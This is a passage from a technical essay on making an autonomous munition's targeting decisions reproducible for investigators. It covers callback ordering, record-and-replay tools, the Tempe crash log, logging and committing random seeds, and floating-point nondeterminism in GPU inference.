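The same two measurements can produce one truck or two, depending on the order in which the software processes them. If they produce two, the software may choose between targets of which one doesn't exist. Measurement timestamps don't show which case occurred. If the radar measured first but its message arrived late, an investigator who sorts the log by measurement time will get one truck where the munition had two. The recorder therefore has to number the messages in the order in which the software processed them.

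ROS 2, a common robotics framework, does not fix the order of callbacks by default. Callbacks are functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. They belong to components called nodes, which usually run as separate processes. ROS 2 can run on simulated time, but this controls only the clock readings, not the order of callbacks.

*RSLCPP*, a software library from the Technical University of Munich, runs all the nodes in one single-threaded process, which executes callbacks in the order they became ready. Simulated time stops until every ready callback has finished, then jumps to the next timer. A slow processor takes longer but goes through the same steps. Because calculations take no simulated time, the library lets engineers add message delays to imitate a real computer.

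*RSLCPP*'s developers tested it with a set of nodes whose internal state was a hash that changed with every callback, so swapping the order of two callbacks would change the final value. Each callback also slept for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. They ran the test 100 times on each of six processors, and all 600 runs ended with identical hashes. They then replayed a recorded drive through a program that estimates a vehicle's movement from lidar scans. Under ordinary ROS 2, the error varied from run to run on two of the processors, and a small ARM chip was too slow to keep up. Under *RSLCPP*, every run gave the same result on every processor tested.

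Even ordinary ROS 2 gave exactly repeatable results on one desktop processor. A developer who tested only on that machine could have concluded that the software was deterministic, so repeatability tests need to include the weapon's own computer under realistic load.

The developers intend the library for simulation and debugging, not for deployed robots. It also imposes its own order, so an investigator who ran the munition's nodes in it would get the same answer every time, but perhaps not the answer the munition got. To reproduce a flight, she needs the order that occurred during it.

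Recording that order need not slow the software much. *Capturing High-level Nondeterminism in Concurrent Programs* (Aumayr, Marr and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that records only the order and outcome of operations in which parts of a program interact, and recomputes everything else during replay. For components that communicate only by messages, the tool logs the sequence of messages and of the delayed results that components return to one another. For threads that share memory, it logs the order in which they acquire locks, which give one thread at a time access to the data, and whether any wait timed out. On a benchmark of message-passing programs, recording slowed execution by 10% on average and 23% at worst. The method doesn't cover threads that access shared memory without a lock, which is a good reason to forbid such access in a weapon's decision software.

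### Replay tests on robots and aircraft

In the most realistic test, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003, *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*) added recording and replay to an ABB industrial robot controller with about 2.5 million lines of code and 70 tasks. They logged external inputs, messages between tasks and every switch from one task to another. An interrupt can stop a task in the middle of a calculation, so they also had to mark exactly where that happened. They recorded checksums of the processor's registers and the task's working memory along with the address of the current instruction, because a loop passes the same address many times.

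They saved the internal state of only three tasks, which used about 60% of the processor's time and accounted for over 96% of the data flow. Saving the state of the most demanding task, 8,192 bytes each time it ran, took 3% of processor time, and logging the task switches took 0.05%. The full recording took up 2 megabytes per second. This overhead was low enough to leave the recorder on permanently. Turning it off after testing would change the software's timing, so the fielded system would no longer match the one tested.

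To save space, the team left out variables that kept their starting values during test runs. This is risky for a weapon, because a variable that never changed in testing may change in a flight that somebody needs to investigate. The study concluded that replay was feasible in software of this size, but it reported the overhead of recording without counting how many replays matched.

The same team tried the recording half of the method on a Saab system that warns military pilots of surrounding radars. They used 20 of its roughly 90 tasks and logged messages and task switches. Logging took about 2% of processor time and produced 12 to 15 kilobytes of data per second. They did not log internal state or external inputs, and did not attempt a replay. The test shows that a recorder can fit into military avionics, but a complete record would take more processor time and produce more data.

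Li's Traceable World State, from October 2026, works at a higher level, storing a snapshot of a robot's estimates about the objects around it, followed by a numbered series of updates. It rejects any update written for a different version of the snapshot. Li sampled 50 frames from each of 103 simulated episodes of a humanoid robot and replayed the resulting 5,150 updates. Every replay reached the same final state as the original episode.

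Comparing only the final states is a lenient test, because a later update can overwrite an earlier error. A plain text log of the same updates also preserved the correct final values in every undamaged trial. More importantly, state replay does not rerun perception. At the junction, it would reproduce the belief that the southern truck might be a launcher, and could identify the video frame behind that belief, but it would not run the recognition software on the frame again.

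ArduPilot's replay reruns the vehicle's navigation filter, which combines sensor data into an estimate of position and movement. If the user turned on replay logging before the flight, a desktop program can run the logged inputs through the filter again and log the new estimates alongside the originals. A script then compares the two sets message by message, and in the documented example it checked 66,495 messages and found no errors. That flight was simulated and the replay covers only the filter, but comparing every output is a much stricter test than comparing final states. Users can also change a setting and replay the same flight to see how the estimates would have differed.

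None of these tests followed a decision from camera frames through a neural network to an action on a real vehicle. Each supports part of the method, so a buyer should still ask to see it work on the complete weapon.

### What logged state added to video in Tempe

Investigators need a log of some internal values even if a replay can recompute them. They can check the replay against the logged values, and they still have something to work with if the replay fails. The Tempe crash shows how much they can learn from such a log without a replay.

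On video, the pedestrian first becomes visible about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. Someone who had only the video might conclude that nobody could have reacted in time. The footage was misleadingly dark, though, and in a later test under the same lighting a police officer in the same car could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. The car's log was more informative still. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) used it to list what the software made of her:

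| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
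| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Almost every time the classification changed, the software went back to treating her as stationary. It was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path once the object's classification changed. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. When the software did assign a direction, it used the typical one for a vehicle or bicycle in that lane.

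At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The software then delayed emergency braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do because the company feared false alarms. Video could not have shown any of this, and a log of the car's speed and steering would have shown only that the car barely slowed.

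The log showed the pattern, but investigators needed to know the design to explain it. They also depended on Uber for the data and the playback. They could check part of the data against Volvo's control modules, which had recorded the car's movements for 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and the two sources agreed. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so the classification data had no independent check.

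At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software planned a gradual slowdown, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had begun by then. A recorder should log both when the software issues a command and when the brakes, or a weapon's fins, respond.

Uber later tested the crash scenario with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The NTSB's automation report describes this test as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, but the NTSB's final report describes it as a simulation of the circumstances, using the pedestrian's known positions. Only a run on the original sensor data would test whether the new software could recognise her from what the car sensed.

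The new version also contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which of them would have prevented the crash. To find out, Uber could have rerun version 2018.071.3p1 on the recorded data, confirmed that it produced the original classifications, and then changed only the rule that discarded her earlier positions. The automation report mentions no such run.

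## Making random choices repeatable

The munition's software can make the random choice at the road junction repeatable by saving the number it drew, or by saving only the seed, from which the investigator can recompute every draw of the flight. Saving only the seed takes almost no space, but it often fails to reproduce the draws.

### What a seed fixes

An ordinary pseudorandom generator has an internal state $q$ of its own, which it changes by a fixed rule at every draw:

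$$q_{n+1} = f(q_n), \qquad r_n = g(q_n)$$

The seed determines the first state, and the functions $f$ and $g$ determine everything after that. The value of each draw therefore depends on how many draws came before it, so threads that share one generator may get different values on replay.

Suppose a second munition of the same type starts Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, with the seed 42. One thread makes small random changes of course so that gunners can't predict the flight path. Another chooses between trucks by the same rule as before, where 0.5 or higher means the southern one. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, list the first values that this generator produces from this seed:

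| Draw | Value | In flight | In the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37454 | Course change | Course change |
| 2 | 0.79654 | Course change | Course change |
| 3 | 0.95071 | Target choice: southern truck | Course change |
| 4 | 0.18343 | Course change | Target choice: northern truck |
| 5 | 0.73199 | Course change | Course change |

In the replay, the course thread happened to run slightly earlier and drew a third number before the target choice. The target choice therefore got the fourth value instead of the third, and the replayed munition attacked the other truck. The investigator had the right seed and code, but a log containing only the seed would not show her what went wrong.

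A software update can cause the same problem if it switches the function that produces the numbers. The function behind the table uses one generator output per number. Another function in the same code combines two outputs to get a more precise fraction. With seed 42, it returns 0.37454, 0.95071 and 0.73199, skipping every second value in the table.

The same seed may produce different numbers in different libraries, starting with the first. Bertrand and colleagues gave seed 42 to four Python interfaces that all run Mersenne Twister and got four different first values: 0.63943 from Python's own module, 0.37454 from the older interface of the NumPy library, 0.54199 from NumPy's newer one and 0.88227 from PyTorch. The generator's state takes up about 2.4 kilobytes, so each library has to expand a short seed to fill it, and they don't all do this the same way. When the researchers copied the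 complete state across instead, three of the interfaces produced the same fractions. PyTorch's still differed, because it converts the generator's integers into fractions by its own method and keeps only 24 bits.

The manifest therefore has to identify the generator's library and version, and every checkpoint has to include the generator's state.

### Computing one draw on its own

Designers can give each thread its own generator, so that an extra course change no longer affects the target choice. But the order of draws still matters within each thread. If the replay detects an extra pair of similar trucks early in the flight, every later target choice will use the wrong random number.

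Salmon, Moraes and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Random Numbers*, describe generators without this weakness. A counter-based generator computes the $n$th number directly:

$$r_n = b_k(n)$$

Here $k$ is a key, which serves as the seed, $n$ is a counter, and $b$ is a function that scrambles the counter thoroughly. An investigator can compute draw 5,000 without computing the 4,999 before it.

Philox, one of their generators, scrambles the counter in rounds. In its simplest version, each round takes two words $L$ and $R$, multiplies $R$ by a fixed constant $M$, and forms a new pair:

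$$L' = \text{low half of } (R \times M), \qquad R' = \text{high half of } (R \times M) \oplus k \oplus L$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The key changes by a fixed amount between rounds. After ten rounds, neighbouring counters give outputs with no detectable relation to each other. Threefry, another generator by Salmon and colleagues, achieves this in 20 rounds of additions, bit rotations and exclusive ors. They divided each generator's numbers into streams in at least 89 different ways, some with deliberately regular counters, and found no flaw using a standard suite of statistical tests. This result is reassuring for a weapon because its decision numbers would count upwards.

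A 128-bit counter has room for meaningful labels. The munition's could hold:

- the number of the decision (64 bits)
- the purpose of the draw, such as 1 for a target choice and 2 for a course change (32 bits)
- the number of the draw within that decision (32 bits)

Because an extra course change now has its own label, it does not affect the target choice. The investigator can recompute the draw at the junction from the key and these three labels, even if the rest of the flight's records are lost. Physicists already use this approach. *Random number generators for massively parallel simulations on GPU* (2012) suggests using the counter for the simulation step and the key for the particle.

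The scheme fails if labels repeat. If the flight computer restarts and counts decisions from 1 again, the munition will reuse its earlier draws, so the label should also include the number of restarts. If every munition in a salvo has the same key, they may all draw 0.62 at their first target choice and dive on the same truck, which the random rule was meant to prevent. Labels also shouldn't depend on timing. If two threads take decision numbers from a shared counter in whatever order they arrive, the labels vary from run to run, so it is safer to use the number of the current pass through the decision loop.

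Philox and Threefry are fast, but according to the documentation of Random123, the library Salmon and Moraes wrote for them, they are unsuitable for security. A weapon's draws are a security matter if an enemy could gain an advantage by predicting them. Salmon and colleagues also built a counter-based generator on AES, the US government's standard cipher. Without special hardware, it took about 31 processor cycles per byte, or about 500 for a 16-byte block. At 50 draws a second, it would use about 25,000 cycles a second, which is negligible even for a slow chip. AES therefore seems the better choice for a weapon.

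Designers should also check their generator against published test values, because not all libraries implement the same algorithm faithfully. Bertrand and colleagues found that NumPy's Philox generator advances its counter before producing any output, TensorFlow's skips values when it generates 32-bit integers, and PyTorch's doesn't let the user set half of the counter.

### Logging the seed, the draws or both

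Suppose the munition makes 50 draws a second for 20 minutes, which is 60,000 draws. If each log entry has 8 bytes for the value and 8 for a shortened label, the three options compare as follows:

| What the software logs | Size | What the investigator can do | What she can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 16 bytes | Recompute the draws, if their order or labels are the same | Nothing about the draws, because she has no values to compare |
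| Every drawn value | 960,000 bytes | Feed the values into the replay without running the generator | Extra, missing or reordered draws |
| Both | 960,016 bytes | Either | Also a wrong seed, a faulty or different generator, and damaged or edited entries |

A log of drawn values is more robust than a seed for running a replay, because it works even if nobody can find the right version of the generator. But it gives no evidence of where the values came from. If somebody changes a 0.31 to 0.62, the edited log looks just as plausible as the original.

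With both, the investigator can recompute all 60,000 draws and compare them with the log. A single mismatch suggests that the log entry was damaged or edited, while mismatches from the first draw onwards suggest the wrong seed or generator. If the draws from a shared generator match up to some point and are then off by one position, she should look for an extra draw.

Logging both the seed and the draws is worth the space. The whole list of draws takes up about 1 megabyte, compared with 40 megabytes for a single checkpoint in the earlier example. The unit can also keep a copy of the seed on the ground, where it will survive even if the recorder is destroyed.

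Hardware random sources need different treatment because they measure physical noise, such as electrical noise in a chip, and have no seed from which to recompute their output. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a civilian case, the US State Department's yearly lottery for 50,000 immigration visas. The lottery software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running the same code again would have produced different winners.

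The simplest method is to read the hardware random number source once before launch, log the result and use it as the seed. Designers may instead want to draw new random numbers from the hardware during flight, since an enemy who reads the seed from a captured munition could work out its future choices. In that case, the software has to log every value before using it.

Some random draws are easy to miss because the programmer never asked for them. Python, for example, picks a random number each time it starts and uses it when storing text, which can change the order in which a program reads a set of names. Testers can find such cases by restarting the software many times on the same recorded inputs.

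### From a draw to an action

A correct draw still doesn't guarantee the correct action. Suppose the munition chooses among three actions: attack now with probability 0.5, circle once more with 0.3, or search elsewhere with 0.2. The software adds up the probabilities to get two boundaries and compares the draw $r$ with them:

- attack if $r < 0.5$
- circle if $0.5 \le r < 0.8$
- search elsewhere if $r \ge 0.8$

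A draw of 0.79995 makes the munition circle. In the replay, slightly different rounding in the neural network moves the upper boundary from 0.8 to 0.7999. The same draw now sends the munition to search elsewhere.

This happens only if the draw falls in the narrow strip between the old boundary and the new one. If two boundaries each shift by 0.0001, the strips have a combined width of 0.0002, which is also the chance of a flip per draw. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of at least one flip is

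$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{1000} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18 per cent. If all 60,000 draws of the flight chose among three actions in this way, the investigator should expect about 12 flips. With shifts a thousand times smaller, the chance of any flip in the whole flight would be about 1.2 per cent.

The software should therefore log the probabilities and the chosen action as well as the draw. The investigator can then check the choice rule and the probabilities separately. She applies the logged draw to the logged probabilities to see whether the rule gives the logged action, and she compares the logged probabilities with those from her replay. If the rule gives the logged action but the probabilities differ in the fifth decimal place, she knows that the cause is arithmetic. Three probabilities of 4 bytes each and 1 byte for the action add 780,000 bytes to this flight's log.

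She can also judge whether rounding could plausibly explain why a replay made a different choice. The draw of 0.79995 was only 0.00005 from a boundary, so rounding could matter there. At the junction, the munition drew 0.62 and the boundary was 0.5, so if a replay with the same draw attacks the northern truck, rounding of the boundary can't be the reason.

The log must store these numbers exactly. Rounding the draw to three decimals would change 0.79995 to 0.800, which selects a different action. Libraries also differ in how they turn integers into fractions, so the log should ideally store the integer that the generator produced.

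The order of the options matters too. Suppose the software attacks the second truck in its list when the draw is 0.5 or higher. If the original run detected the northern truck first but the replay detects the southern one first, the same draw of 0.62 now selects the northern truck. Designers can prevent this by sorting the trucks by something that doesn't depend on timing, such as position.

Software for language models often avoids a list of boundaries altogether. It adds a separate random amount to each option's raw score and picks the highest total:

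$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

$z_i$ is the raw score, $g_i$ is the random amount and $T$ is a setting that controls how much chance matters. If a weapon's designers derived each $g_i$ from the key and a stable label for truck $i$, the order of the list would no longer affect the choice. SGLang, a program for running language models, derives these amounts from a seed that users can set for each request. But as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, SGLang's developers also had to make the arithmetic behind the scores repeatable, because small differences in the scores can still change which option wins a near tie.

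In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave a trusted copy of a language model the same seed as the original run and compared the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each chose. More than 98% matched exactly, and small numerical differences accounted for the rest. They then measured how far each mismatched token was from being chosen by the trusted copy, so that near ties counted for little. With one model, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a changed setting, even when the two copies ran on different chips.

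A single target choice is far too little data for such a test, but a log with thousands of course changes could be enough. If all of those match and the target choice doesn't, the investigator has good reason to suspect that somebody changed its entry.

### Showing that nobody picked the seed afterwards

Suppose the driver's family accuses the operator of picking the flatbed himself, and he replies that the munition selected it at random. Kroll and colleagues explain that this defence is hard to refute because any outcome that some random value could have produced is consistent with the rules, and a computer can try thousands or millions of values in minutes. Half of all possible seeds would send the munition south, so a dishonest operator would need about two attempts to find one. He could then write a new list of draws to match it.

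He can protect himself against this suspicion by committing to the seed in advance:

1. Before the mission, he generates a random 128-bit seed and computes its SHA-256 hash together with the munition's serial number and the mission number.
2. He deposits the hash with an inspector outside his chain of command, who gives him a dated receipt.
3. The munition flies with that seed and logs its draws.
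4. If somebody questions the strike, he reveals the seed. The investigator hashes it with the same two numbers, compares the result with the deposit, and recomputes the draws.

Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing such a commitment in a newspaper or an official gazette. If an army published one for each weapon launch, the enemy could count the munitions in the air, so the army might instead publish one hash of the day's whole list. The seed must also be long, because anyone with a good graphics card could hash all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds within seconds and find the one that matches the commitment. Each flight needs its own seed, so that revealing one after an incident doesn't expose the others.

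A match proves that the seed hasn't changed since the inspector received the hash, but not that the operator chose it fairly. He could have tried several seeds before the deposit and kept one that gave a draw above 0.5 for the first target choice. The counter-based design makes this easier, because he can compute that draw without simulating the flight.

Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing in a value that the decision-maker can't control. The operator would deposit the hash of a secret, an outside party would then announce a random number, and the munition's key would be a hash of the secret, that number and the serial number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random data every few minutes for such purposes, but some people distrust the institute because it once approved a generator that probably had a National Security Agency backdoor. The army could combine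 values from several sources, so that only one of them needs to be honest.

The operator may still be able to get the result he wants. If he can read the keys of ten munitions on the rack, he can launch the one whose first draw suits him, so the loading equipment should not show him the keys. He might also cancel the munition's choice and make it choose again until it picks the truck he wants. Each choice would be properly random, so only a log of every cancelled attempt would reveal what he did. Or he could deposit several hashes for one flight and open the most convenient one. The inspector can prevent this by accepting only one hash per munition for each mission.

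The deposit also doesn't show that the munition used the seed. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that made the random drawing, and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. For the munition, an investigator can check that the logged draws match the deposited seed, but this evidence is only as reliable as the protection of the log. If the operator refuses to reveal the seed, or reveals one that doesn't match, the investigator knows that the operator broke the procedure but not why. Kroll and colleagues note that an authority could then assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

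Finally, a fair draw does not show whether the rule behind it was acceptable. The seed can show that 0.62 came up by chance, but not that the software should have been choosing at random between a launcher and a load of pipes. The operator should deposit the version manifest's hash along with the seed's, so that nobody can change the 0.05 margin afterwards either.

An army may not want to reveal its software even to an investigator. For such cases, Kroll and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a committed program produced a given result from committed inputs without disclosing the program or the inputs. These proofs take a great deal of computation for neural networks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a language model with seven billion parameters. A munition's recognition network would be much smaller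 and so need less computation. Proving only the random draw and the choice between two logged scores would take even less, but that proof would not cover the network that gave the flatbed a score of 0.77.

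## Getting the same arithmetic twice

Even with the right random draw, a replay can select the wrong truck because the neural network returns slightly different scores. The network does the same additions and multiplications on a given frame every time, but the computer may do the additions in a different order, which can change the total in computer arithmetic.

### How the order of addition changes a score

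Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. The 16-bit version known as half precision keeps 11 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones from there to 4,096. Adding two ones to 2,048 can therefore give two different totals:

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048$$

$$2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

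In the first line, 2,049 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. The second 1 is lost to rounding in the same way. In the second line, the ones first add up to 2, which is large enough not to be rounded away.

Extra digits make these errors smaller but don't remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab on large language models (LLMs), gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic. A program added eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

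A neural network consists largely of long sums. Each value $y$ in a layer is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where the $x_i$ are values from the layer before, the $w_i$ are weights, and $n$ is often in the thousands. A graphics processor (GPU) saves time by dividing such sums among many cores. Suppose the products are 2048, 1, 1 and 1, in half precision. One core adding from left to right gets 2,048. Two cores that take two products each get 2,048 and 2, which makes 2,050. The exact sum is 2,051, so both are wrong, but the investigator doesn't need the exact sum. She needs the one that the munition got.

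The number format partly determines whether such a difference matters at the road junction. Many AI systems use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Suppose the network's raw launcher score for the southern truck lies between 8 and 16, where bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If it comes out one step lower in the replay, the truck's final score falls from 0.77 to 0.759. The gap to the northern truck grows from 0.04 to 0.051, the random rule no longer applies, and the replayed munition attacks the launcher. One step in half precision would lower the final score only to 0.769, and one step in 32-bit arithmetic would change only the seventh decimal place. But differences from earlier layers can add up to more than one step.

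Most differences in the arithmetic are harmless. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), a study of AI models that read medical images, notes that they show only when the top two answers score so closely that a small difference changes which one leads. But one changed answer can invalidate the rest of the replay, because the recorded frames no longer match what the replayed munition is doing.

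In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a language model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again alongside other requests, and compared the outputs token by token. Hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, but most outputs then differed again almost immediately. An investigator should therefore look for the first mismatch in a replay and ignore the number of later ones.

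### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication are known as kernels. Most of the trouble comes from which kernel runs and how it divides its sums. A tester can separate the causes by running the same recorded frames twice and changing one thing between the runs:

| What the tester changes | Cause if the scores differ | Remedy |
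|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish | Kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed order |
| Restarts the software, or rebuilds it from the same model | The software chooses kernels by timing them | Keep the built file, or save the choices |
| The number of images that the network processes together | Kernels divide sums differently for different batch sizes | A fixed batch size, or batch-invariant kernels |
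| The chip, driver or library version | The hardware rounds differently, or the library picks another kernel | Keep the same chip model and the complete software |
| The compiler or its settings | The compiler merges or rearranges operations | Keep the compiled program as well as the source code |

Testers should repeat a run with nothing changed before they repeat it on a different chip. If the unchanged runs differ, testers can't tell whether the new chip caused any later difference.

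Unordered additions cause the first kind of difference. When many cores add to one total, the hardware can use atomic additions, which ensure that every addition counts but don't fix their order. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) looked for ways to check what an untrusted data centre had computed, and found that atomic additions were the only reason repeated runs of language models differed under fixed conditions. Atomic additions appeared only in certain kernels for models with integer weights. One Qwen model with eight billion parameters gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another.

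A kernel can avoid atomic additions by having each core sum one group of terms and then adding the group totals in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this barely slows most neural-network operations. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) measured an exception in a small network for data about linked items. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, using an ordered version of a single operation raised the time per input by 81%, from 2.17 to 3.92 milliseconds. A chip from the company Groq ran the same network deterministically in 0.066 milliseconds. One small network is weak evidence for choosing a chip, but it shows that repeatable arithmetic can be fast.

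A computer that uses no atomic additions should get the same scores even when it is busy. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for repeatable language-model output, reports a test in which other work ran on the GPU to disturb its scheduling. Every run gave identical output, although load can still affect timing.

### Rebuilt engines on embedded boards

Developers usually convert a trained network into a faster form before they install it, often using TensorRT on Nvidia chips. According to Nvidia's *How TensorRT Works*, a builder chooses the fastest available kernel for each layer on the target GPU and writes the result to a file called an engine. A second program then loads the engine and runs it.

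The builder times the candidate kernels to find the fastest. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns that when two candidates take about the same time, system noise can determine which one the builder picks. Engines from separate builds usually add numbers in different orders, so they typically don't return bit-identical results.

In *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi, Rai and colleagues measured how often this changes an answer. They used two embedded Nvidia boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the more powerful AGX, which makes the study unusually relevant to drones. The drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia also contained an Nvidia module. They built three engines per board from each of several image-recognition networks and compared the labels the engines gave to 60,000 images.

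On the AGX, three builds of the Inception-v4 network were compared in pairs, and the pairs disagreed on 296, 461 and 497 images. Two builds of another network, VGG-16, agreed on every image, but the third differed from both on 269. A tester who compared only the matching pair would have concluded that rebuilding was safe. Builds from different boards disagreed on 288 to 485 images, depending on the network and the pair.

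A disagreement on 300 of 60,000 images is 0.5%. At that rate, a two-minute recording with 3,600 frames would contain about 18 frames with a different label. A weapon's recording could contain far fewer, because Shafi and colleagues had deliberately added noise to the images, so much in half of them that the networks mislabelled more than 85%. Such images probably produce more near ties than clear video does, though smoke, dust and camouflage could produce them too.

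Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. On 5,000 clean images, the error rates of engines from the two boards differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, since a rebuilt engine can misclassify some images the old one got right and correctly classify others it got wrong. So an army that accepts a new build because it scores as well as the old one may be fielding software that would make a different choice at the junction.

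Rebuilding also changed the speed. Three AGX engines for the network ResNet-18 averaged 13.9, 9.2 and 9.0 milliseconds per image with a profiling tool running. A difference of almost 5 milliseconds could affect whether the munition has finished processing its last video frame before it chooses a truck.

The boards and software in that study are several generations old. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's manual, *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, competing kernels could run at different precisions, which may explain some of the disagreements. Since version 11.0, TensorRT has required the model to specify the precision of every value. New engines may therefore disagree less often, but their kernels can still add numbers in different orders.

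The simplest solution is to build one engine, test it and copy that file to every munition of the type. In *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, daniel.widmann asked whether one engine always gives the same result for the same input. The reply was that it should. A forum reply is no guarantee, so the manufacturer should check this on the weapon's own board.

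The version manifest needs the hash of the engine file, because a hash of the original weights doesn't show which kernels the builder chose. NVIDIA warns that loading an engine amounts to running native code without a sandbox, so an investigator who recovers an engine from a wreck should compare its hash with the manifest before loading it.

If a manufacturer has to rebuild, it can use NVIDIA's editable timing cache, which records the builder's choices and lets engineers impose them on a later build. This requires engineers to enable the cache for the original build and keep both the cache and the logs, so the contract should include these steps.

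Some software selects its kernels again every time it starts. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes earlier research that traced varying outputs to short speed tests just before a network runs. In a munition, the kernels selected by such tests would be part of the internal state from power-up. Designers should turn the tests off, or at least log which kernels are selected.

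### Batch size and the 80 answers

Language-model servers process requests from many users together, in batches, to keep the GPU busy. Thinking Machines Lab sent one such system the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It had turned off deliberate randomness, so the software always took the token with the highest score, but it still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, until the model named Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

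Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model gave different results for the same input because the batch size changed with the number of requests the server was handling. A common explanation had been that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the model used no atomic additions, whose results can depend on that order. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was the same to the last bit.

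Ordinary kernels change how they compute sums depending on the batch size. When a batch has many requests, each core can compute whole sums. When it has only a few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the parts at the end. A request can therefore get a slightly different result just because other users sent requests at the same moment.

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms for a given input in the same order, whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one fixed set of block sizes for all batches and never split a sum between cores. This made multiplication about 20% slower than with Nvidia's library.

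That approach would be too slow for attention, the step in which a language model combines information from all earlier tokens, because a single request can involve very long sums. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 when it needs four cores, and into two parts of 500 when it needs two. The batch-invariant version fixes the part size at 256, so it always divides the 1,000 terms into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

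With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved attention kernel cut it to 42.

A weapon has no other users, but its batch size may still vary. If the munition's software crops each vehicle from the video frame and sends all the crops through the recognition network together, the batch size is the number of vehicles detected. With two trucks in view, the arrival of a third vehicle could change the last digits of both trucks' scores, and so could a false detection during the replay.

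Designers can prevent this by always processing, say, 16 images and filling empty places with blank ones. Gond and colleagues explain that most GPU kernels treat every place in a batch alike as long as the total size stays fixed, so a truck's position in the list doesn't matter. In Cankaya's tests, the contents of the other places never affected the first result. If there are more than 16 vehicles, the software can run a second batch of 16.

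Testers should try every batch size up to the maximum. Cankaya found that neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results by coincidence, and that the sizes that matched depended on the length of the input.

### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Several groups have since looked for faster methods. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed without changing the kernels, much as the blank images above do. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding for the same purpose. In its tests, batch-invariant kernels slowed every type of operation in a language model, and matrix multiplication and attention accounted for most of the extra time. *EigenAI* uses custom deterministic kernels written for one family of Nvidia GPUs.

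| Measured by | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels | 62% more time for 1,000 requests |
| Gond and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels | 56% fewer tokens per second with 11 simultaneous requests |
| *BlockLock* | Batch-invariant kernels | More than twice the latency |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| *EigenAI* | Deterministic kernels for one GPU family | About 1.8% more latency |

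These figures come from different models, chips and baselines, and EigenAI's developers were measuring their own product. The high overheads are partly due to unfinished software. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speed, and the matrix kernel that Gond and colleagues timed reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for Nvidia's, because it lacked several of the usual optimisations. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 model.

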